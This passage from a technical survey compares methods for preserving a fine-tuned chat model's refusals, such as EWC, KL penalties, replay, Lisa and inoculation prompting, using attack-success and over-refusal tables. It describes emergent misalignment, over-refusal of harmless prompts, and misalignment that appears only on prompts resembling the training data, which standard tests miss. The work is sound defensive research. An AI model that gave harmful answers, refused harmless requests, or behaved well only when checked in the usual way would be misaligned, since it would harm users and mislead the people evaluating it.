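At g = 0 the second term vanishes and the layer gives its old output. The penalty should apply to the product tanh(g)uᵢ. Penalizing g alone would repeat the mistake of penalizing B and A separately, because the values uᵢ can grow while g shrinks.

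When an ordinary prefix is trained on successive tasks, EWC can use its parameters after task one, θ₁, as the anchor and penalize movement away from them during task two. The 10-position prefix described earlier has 2.6 million parameters, so its table of importances takes about 10 MB, compared with many gigabytes for LoRA. To protect refusals, the team would measure the importances on protected prompts with the first prefix in place. This preserves whatever refusals the model had after task one, including any weakness that the first prefix introduced.

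### Constraints that carry over

Activation and output constraints don't need anchor values for the parameters. The program runs the protected prompts once without the prefix, to get the reference activations or probabilities, and once with it. The loss compares the two runs at the same text tokens, and training updates only the prefix keys and values. Replay on stored answers or logits works the same way whichever parameters are trainable.

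Unlike a new LoRA adapter, a new prefix changes the model's behavior as soon as it is added, so a KL penalty starts above zero and at first pushes training to undo that change. A long prefix can make the change larger. Li and Liang got their best summarization results with 200 prefix positions. If all keys had scores of zero, a token that can attend to 100 text tokens would give two thirds of its attention to a prefix of that length.

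The formula for o also suggests penalizing s on protected prompts, a constraint specific to prefixes. If s were zero in every head and layer, each layer would receive its old input and give its old output, so the model would behave as before on those prompts. The penalty needs no reference run. It would be stricter than necessary, because a prefix can draw attention harmlessly when o_prefix is close to o_old. No published test supports this penalty yet.

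Null-space methods need more care with prefix tuning than with LoRA. A LoRA adapter has no effect on a protected activation if its input directions are orthogonal to that activation. But a prefix key orthogonal to a protected query still gets a score of zero, which gives it a weight of 1 before normalization, so it still draws attention. Orthogonality does help when applied to the change in the prefix since the last task. If each key moves by Δpᵢ with q·Δpᵢ = 0, all attention shares for that query stay the same. For the output to stay the same, the value changes must also cancel, with Σ fᵢΔuᵢ = 0. Null-space prompt tuning, developed for image classifiers, projects prompt updates in a similar way to preserve earlier tasks. Like EWC on a prefix, it protects the model's behavior with the previous prompt, so it can't by itself protect the behavior the model had before any prompt was added.

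### Separate prompts for separate tasks

Most continual-learning methods for prompts avoid interference by giving tasks separate parameters. They differ in how they choose among prompts:

- L2P keeps a pool of prompts, each with a learned key, and selects those whose keys best match the frozen model's encoding of the input. Tasks can share prompts, so the separation is only partial.
- DualPrompt combines one prompt shared by all tasks with a separate prompt for each task. Later training can still change the shared one.
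- CODA-Prompt builds a prompt for each input as a weighted sum of learned components. It freezes the old components and adds new ones for each task.
- Progressive Prompts, designed for language models, places each new prompt alongside the frozen earlier ones and needs to know which task an input belongs to.

These methods protect what earlier prompts learned, but an aligned model's refusals are in the frozen weights, and any active prompt can override them. A system could run without a prompt when a request matches no known task, and it would then behave exactly like the reference model. But this has the weakness described for COLA, since someone who disguises a harmful request as a math problem may activate the math prompt.

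### Limits of prefixes and the evidence on safety

Prefix tuning is more limited than LoRA in how it can change a model. In the formula above, the prefix multiplies the attention to every text token by the same factor, 1 − s, so a head that attends twice as much to one word as to another still does so with the prefix, at least in the first layer, where the inputs are unchanged. With a single prefix position, o_prefix is also the same vector for every query. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) cites work by Petrov and colleagues for the view that prefix tuning does best when it steers the model toward a mix of tasks learned in pretraining. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence that shifts a model's predictions among patterns it already knows, and argue that some target tasks require changing the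 weights.

These limits do little to protect refusals. An aligned model usually already has the knowledge and language skills to comply with a harmful request, so a prefix doesn't have to teach it anything new to make it comply.

There is little direct evidence on how prefix tuning affects safety. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot et al., 2025) tested 235 models made by fine-tuning four chat models on harmless conversations. It compared LoRA and IA³, which rescales activations inside the model, with prompt tuning and P-Tuning, which train prompt vectors. Safety tended to improve slightly with LoRA and IA³ and to decline with the two prompt methods. P-Tuning was the least stable, and its largest safety losses were on Mistral.

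Taraghi and colleagues left out prefix tuning because their software did not support it for some of the models, although it was the third most common adapter method in their survey of Hugging Face. Prompt tuning is only a rough substitute because it trains vectors only at the input, and Li and Liang found the input-only version of prefix tuning considerably weaker at learning tasks. The comparison also used the same learning rates for every method, so LoRA may look safer partly because it learned less at those rates. The experiments included no KL penalty, replay or other protective method, so how well such methods preserve refusals during prefix tuning is still unknown.

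## Choosing a constraint: comparisons on the same adapter

Most of the papers so far test one kind of constraint, each with its own models and safety tests. Two studies compare several kinds on the same adapter, and a third repeats part of the comparison.

### Six continual-learning methods after safety training

Alssum and colleagues compared the methods on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B from the opening example, using the same rank-8 LoRA settings and learning rate throughout. The methods that replay safety examples had 250 to draw on for the math and sentiment-labeling tasks, and 500 for the code task.

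They tested EWC, A-GEM, DER and three other methods:

- LwF borrows its name from Li and Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting*, but it penalizes the squared change in the model's last hidden state instead of its output probabilities. It measures this change on the customer's data.
- Refresh Learning replays stored refusals. Before each update it takes a small, noisy step that raises the loss, mostly in weights that matter little to safety, so that the model doesn't memorize the buffer.
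- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after both stages, and keeps the larger one.

The table shows results on clean customer data. Each cell lists the attack success rate (ASR), then accuracy on the new task.

| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
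| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |

The three methods that use safety examples during training have the lowest ASR on math and code. The accuracy they lose is hard to measure. On the 500-problem math test, plain LoRA and DER differ by 14 problems, which could be chance, but Refresh Learning's loss of 8 points on sentiment is too large to be chance.

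The study then made a tenth of the customer's data harmful and added SafeLoRA and two other methods designed for safety. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. Lisa alternates between safety data and customer data, and keeps the weights from moving far in either phase. On math, the ASR was 76.7% with plain LoRA, 24.4% with SafeLoRA, 5.8% with SafeInstr and 1.8% with Lisa. SafeLoRA hardly helped on sentiment, leaving the ASR at 72.4%.

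With more harmful data, the ASR after math training changed as follows.

| Harmful share | Plain LoRA | LwF | Lisa | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

DER also did well on two other models trained on math. With DER, Mistral-7B had an ASR of 7.1% and solved 48.2% of the problems, compared with 83.7% and 49.8% with plain LoRA. With LwF, it had an ASR of 12.5% but solved only 36.6%. Gemma-2B had a lower ASR with Lisa than with DER (0.6% against 4.0%) but solved far fewer problems (21.0% against 32.6%).

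After training on the partly harmful math data, the Llama model refused 1.3% of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts with plain LoRA, 3.0% with LwF, 14.4% with DER and 18.0% with Lisa. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data make DER and Lisa refuse more. The safety training included harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, but they mention only unsafe prompts with refusals when describing the DER buffer, and such a buffer could make the model refuse more. They also don't report how often the model refused harmless prompts before it was trained on the math data. DER may have preserved that rate, as it nearly did for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.

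### Doubts about the EWC and LwF results

Alssum and colleagues give the formula for EWC's loss but don't report the value of λ, how they computed the Fisher information or how many examples they used. They also don't say whether the penalty applies to the entries of B and A or to the product BA, a choice that mattered in the EWC-LoRA experiments.

The results suggest that λ was poorly tuned. On math, EWC lowered accuracy by one point and left most of the damage in place, which is consistent with a λ that is too small. On code, it reduced the number of solved problems from 34 to 14 out of 164, which is consistent with a λ that is too large. The paper reports no search over λ for either task, so the 44.8% ASR on math comes from one untuned version and doesn't show how well a weight penalty can protect refusals.

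LwF's results on 10% harmful data look wrong. Its ASR on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%) is identical to its ASR on clean data, and so is its accuracy on math and sentiment. Two training runs on different data would hardly ever agree so closely, so these entries may be copies of the clean results. That would also help explain the jump to 55.6%. LwF's penalty and the task loss cover the same examples, so doubling the number of harmful examples doesn't change the balance between the two terms on each example. LwF may already have failed at 10%. Its low over-refusal rate, close to plain LoRA's, would fit a model that had largely stopped refusing.

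The clean result is still surprising because the constraint was measured only on math problems. LoRA normally freezes the matrix that converts the last hidden state into logits, so preserving that state is close to matching logits on the math data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that preserving only last-layer features did little to prevent forgetting in CLIP.

LwF may protect trained-in behavior partly because the model learns less from the new data. On clean math data, LwF had the lowest accuracy of the six continual-learning methods on Llama, and it lost 13 points on Mistral. To test this explanation, the comparison would also need a plain LoRA run with a lower learning rate, stopped at the same accuracy as LwF.

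### A third comparison without safety data

Bach and colleagues, whose sample-selection method is covered in the replay section, also tested EWC, O-LoRA and a KL penalty toward the aligned model on the same four harmless datasets. Each cell lists the ASR, then the average task score, both as means over three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 36.7% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 46.5% | 16.6% / 54.2% |
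| KL penalty | 33.5% / 61.0% | 43.6% / 46.4% | 17.8% / 54.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% / 59.5% | 40.2% / 46.2% | 14.1% / 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% / 55.7% | 23.3% / 47.9% | 6.8% / 58.8% |

The KL penalty barely changed the ASR. Based on the earlier sections, we would expect this from an output constraint without safety prompts, but the penalty may also have been too weak, since its strength isn't given in the paper. EWC halved the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B without lowering the task score, so a weight penalty can protect refusals better than the Llama-2 math result suggests.

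Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama less safe, but in their table the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 44.2% to 40.2% on one safety test. On a second test it rose from 27.8% to 31.0%, but that increase was smaller than the variation between seeds.

O-LoRA had the lowest ASR of the four, even though it is designed to avoid the directions used by earlier adapters and a chat model's refusals are not stored in one. Its benefit may come from restricting updates in general, as with the random directions in CLoRA. O-LoRA's ASR on Llama also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, mostly because it changed from one training stage to the next. With the KL penalty, ASR on Llama was 11.0% instead of 43.6% when medical questions came before math, so the order of the tasks mattered more than the penalty.

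### Defenses against emergent misalignment

The second main study concerns emergent misalignment, a different kind of damage in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Kaczér and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with about 5,400 examples per dataset. They then asked the models ordinary open-ended questions, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

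The comparison covered five defenses. On the customer's data, a KL penalty discourages changes in the model's outputs, and LDIFS discourages changes in its residual stream. Preventive steering adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training. Inoculation prompting similarly uses a system prompt during training to tell the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and the developer removes the prompt afterward. The prompt already makes the bad answers more likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt. Interleaving adds harmless instructions paired with good answers to the training data.

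The results in the table are averages over the four datasets. "Narrow task" is the share of misaligned answers on the training topic. A high value counts as success in the study, because a provider wants to stop misalignment from spreading to other topics without blocking what the customer is teaching. A low value would be better for someone who doesn't want the model to give bad medical advice at all.

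| Method | Misaligned, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Narrow task, 7B | Misaligned, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | – |
| Plain LoRA | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | – |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 4.5% |
| Interleaving, random 5% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
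| Interleaving, selected 5% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% |

The incoherence column matters because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent enough. With a weak persona vector, only 0.7% of answers from the model trained on insecure code were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so small differences between methods mean little.

### A penalty that was too strong and one that was too weak

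Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths for each penalty. Averaged over the four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model gave these results.

| Coefficient | KL: misaligned | KL: narrow task | LDIFS: misaligned | LDIFS: narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LoRA) | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 36.0% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% | 19.1% | 36.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 36.0% |
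| 0.3 | 0.0% | 4.5% | 18.6% | 36.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 18.8% | 36.0% |

(The paper's two sets of results for KL at 0.1 differ slightly on legal advice, hence 1.7% here and 1.6% above.)

The KL penalty works as expected. As it gets stronger, misalignment falls first, and learning of the narrow task falls soon after. At a strength of 1.0, the model learns almost nothing of the task.

LDIFS changed neither column, even when the coefficient rose a hundredfold. A strong enough pull toward the old activations would eventually interfere with learning, so all five values were probably too small. An earlier section suggested that LDIFS failed because it treats all directions alike, but this experiment can't test that explanation. The sweep should have continued to larger coefficients until performance on the narrow task dropped.

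To measure how much a defense hinders learning on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In the first altered version, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8. The model trained with plain LoRA solved 30.0% of these problems. With the KL penalty at 0.1, it solved none, the same as before training. The other methods, including LDIFS, scored between 28.5% and 36.7%.

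This failure is more complete than the penalty's formula predicts. With forward KL averaged over tokens and λ = 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the correct token a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 91%. The paper doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence or whether it is averaged over tokens. Reverse KL is much more resistant than forward KL to answers that the reference model almost never gives, and summing over tokens would multiply the effective λ. The paper reports OpSwap only at λ = 0.1, so a smaller coefficient might have allowed the model to learn.

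A model can still learn some new things under a KL penalty. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after plain LoRA and 44.6% with the penalty. The Faroese task requires a lot of new knowledge but doesn't contradict what the model already does, whereas OpSwap requires answers that contradict the reference model's.

The ranking changed again with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 66.3% on GSM8K math and reached 90.7% without any defense. Inoculation prompting (91.0%) and 5% interleaving (91.3%) didn't lower accuracy. The model reached 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1 but only 61.3% with a coefficient of 1.0. With persona vector steering, it ended at 66.0% at the weakest setting and 38.3% at the strongest. This is probably because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement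 learning, and steering makes them worse, which leaves fewer correct answers to reward. In supervised training the answers are fixed, so steering can't change them.

### Selecting examples by perplexity gap

Interleaving works better with well-chosen examples. Kaczér and colleagues score each candidate by how much less probable a misaligned model finds its answer than the aligned model does. They deliberately train several misaligned models on topics other than the customer's. For a candidate d, let L_mis be the average loss per token of these models on the answer and L_al the aligned model's loss. The score is

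s(d) = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε).

If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The small constant ε keeps very short answers from dominating. With losses of 0.05 and 0.01, for example, the score would be 4 without ε but 0.36 with ε = 0.1.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so the final version removes them. When the number of added examples was 5% of the number of training examples, selected examples left about half as much misalignment as random ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, selected and random examples gave similar results at 5%, but misalignment fell to 0.3% at 50%.

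Scoring only has to be done once. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that it adds 0.7 GPU-hours to 100 fine-tuning runs that take 80 GPU-hours in total. They also describe the KL penalty's overhead as negligible, but Bach and colleagues measured 42% more training time with their own KL penalty, close to the 50% that an extra forward pass should add.

A team that wants to protect refusals shouldn't copy the last filtering step, because it removes the examples that show the model refusing, and the study didn't test the model on harmful requests. Keeping some of those examples and checking the over-refusal rate would be a better starting point.

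### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Inoculation prompting is still widely used. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes it as the leading defense against emergent misalignment, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found it at least as good as a variant that teaches the distinction before fine-tuning. But *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a version of interleaving that mixes in the model's reports about itself outperformed it on GPT-4.1.

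Both inoculation and interleaving can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. At that mixture, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Training afterward on 10,000 good answers did not remove the effect.

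After inoculation prompting, the training prompt brought the misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happened less when the model had written the training answers itself. Kaczér and colleagues did not test prompts that resemble the training data, so their figures for interleaving and inoculation may be too favorable.

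### Quantity held and inputs used

The grid below sorts the methods from the two main studies by what they hold fixed and where they measure it. Each percentage is the share of plain LoRA's harm that remained. For example, EWC's 44.8% ASR is 68% of plain LoRA's 66.0%. The figures from Alssum and colleagues are for math training. The training data was clean for every method except SafeLoRA and SafeInstr, which were tested only with harmful data. The figures from Kaczér and colleagues are averages for the 7-billion-parameter model.

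| Held fixed | No inputs | New task's data | Protected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | MagMax 24%, SafeLoRA 32% | – | EWC 68%, Lisa 0% (also trains on stored answers) |
| Activations | – | LwF 4%, LDIFS 100% | – |
| Outputs | – | KL penalty 8% | Refresh Learning 0%, DER 1%, A-GEM 1%, SafeInstr 8%, interleaving 5% to 13% |
| Nothing | – | Persona vector 4%, inoculation prompt 61% | – |

A-GEM and the replay methods are in the outputs row because they use the loss on stored answers. Interleaving uses only harmless prompts.

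The inputs each method uses may explain why holding outputs appears to work best and holding weights worst. Almost every method in the outputs row also trains on protected prompts, while two of the four weight methods use no inputs. Lisa, the strongest weight method, is also the only one of the four that keeps training on safety examples. Neither study tested holding activations on protected prompts, or applying the same output penalty to both kinds of input.

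The comparison between EWC and DER is the closest to fair, since both use safety data but hold different quantities fixed. However, EWC sees those data only before training, and its tuning is unknown. Two experiments described earlier give better evidence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the buffer the same and changed only the training target, which made a large difference to both ASR and over-refusal. In the experiments on coupled constraints, where both constraints used harmful prompts, the weight constraint worked slightly better than the activation constraint. So weight constraints need not be weak when they use the right inputs.

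The KL penalty worked for Kaczér and colleagues but not for Bach and colleagues, possibly because the kind of damage differed. In emergent misalignment, the customer's data contain the bad behavior, so a penalty measured on those data reflects the change directly. After math training, the lost refusals show only on prompts that the data don't contain.

Comparing runs at equal new-task accuracy would separate the effect of what is constrained (weights, activations or outputs) from the effect of the data used for the constraint. The test would constrain each of the three on the same 500 protected prompts and, in separate runs, on the new task's data. Testing these six combinations at five constraint strengths each would take 30 runs.

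### A worked choice for one fine-tune

Suppose a team wants to train an aligned 8-billion-parameter chat model on 5,000 math problems with a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The team has checked the data for harmful examples. It will accept a loss of at most 1 point in math accuracy and, relative to the reference model, a rise of at most 1 point in ASR or over-refusal.

A good first choice is to match the adapter-off model's logits on protected prompts, as in DER. This method has the strongest direct evidence on refusals, and it doesn't penalize the model for changing its answers to math problems. The team might use 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones that look sensitive and 100 ordinary questions. It keeps a separate test set in which some of the harmful requests are disguised. If the adapter-off model's refusals are poor, the team has to correct them first.

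The team then raises the penalty's strength in steps of ten. These results are invented.

| Run | Math accuracy | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 8% |
| Plain LoRA | 68% | 17% | 4% |
| Strength 0.001 | 68% | 16% | 4% |
| Strength 0.01 | 68% | 9% | 6% |
| Strength 0.1 | 67% | 5% | 8% |
| Strength 1 | 55% | 5% | 8% |

At a strength of 0.001 the constraint is too weak, and the results are close to those of plain LoRA, as they were for LDIFS at every strength. At 1 it is too strong, because math accuracy loses more than half of its gain and the ASR is no better than at 0.1. The team would choose 0.1 unless plain LoRA with a lower learning rate can match it.

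The ASR can also stay high when the penalty strength is right. If the model's logits hardly move on the protected prompts but it still complies with harmful requests in the test set, the prompts cover too little. The team should add more varied ones, such as disguised requests, before increasing the penalty. If the ASR is low but over-refusal rises above the reference model's rate, the buffer probably needs more harmless look-alikes. If the model can't learn the task even though the penalty applies only to separate prompts, the task and the protected behavior may depend on the same weights. A higher rank or fewer protected prompts might help.

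A second constraint is worth adding when the first one leaves a specific gap:

- If disguised requests still succeed after the team has added similar ones to the buffer, a null-space projector computed from the core harmful prompts can block part of the damage without a penalty to tune.
- If the customer's data may contain bad advice that the team can't filter out, 5% of interleaved examples, chosen by perplexity gap, add little cost. An inoculation prompt is an option when the team knows which bad trait the data would teach.
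- If general skill falls while refusals hold, the buffer needs more ordinary questions, which doesn't require a new kind of constraint.
- A weight penalty makes most sense when running protected prompts during training is too slow. It should then apply to the product BA, with importances measured on refusals.

The team should compare each combination with the first constraint alone, on the same prompts and at equal math accuracy. Before release, it should also test harmful requests that resemble the training data, such as one written as a math word problem under the customer's own system prompt. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models that seemed safe on standard questions failed on prompts of this kind.
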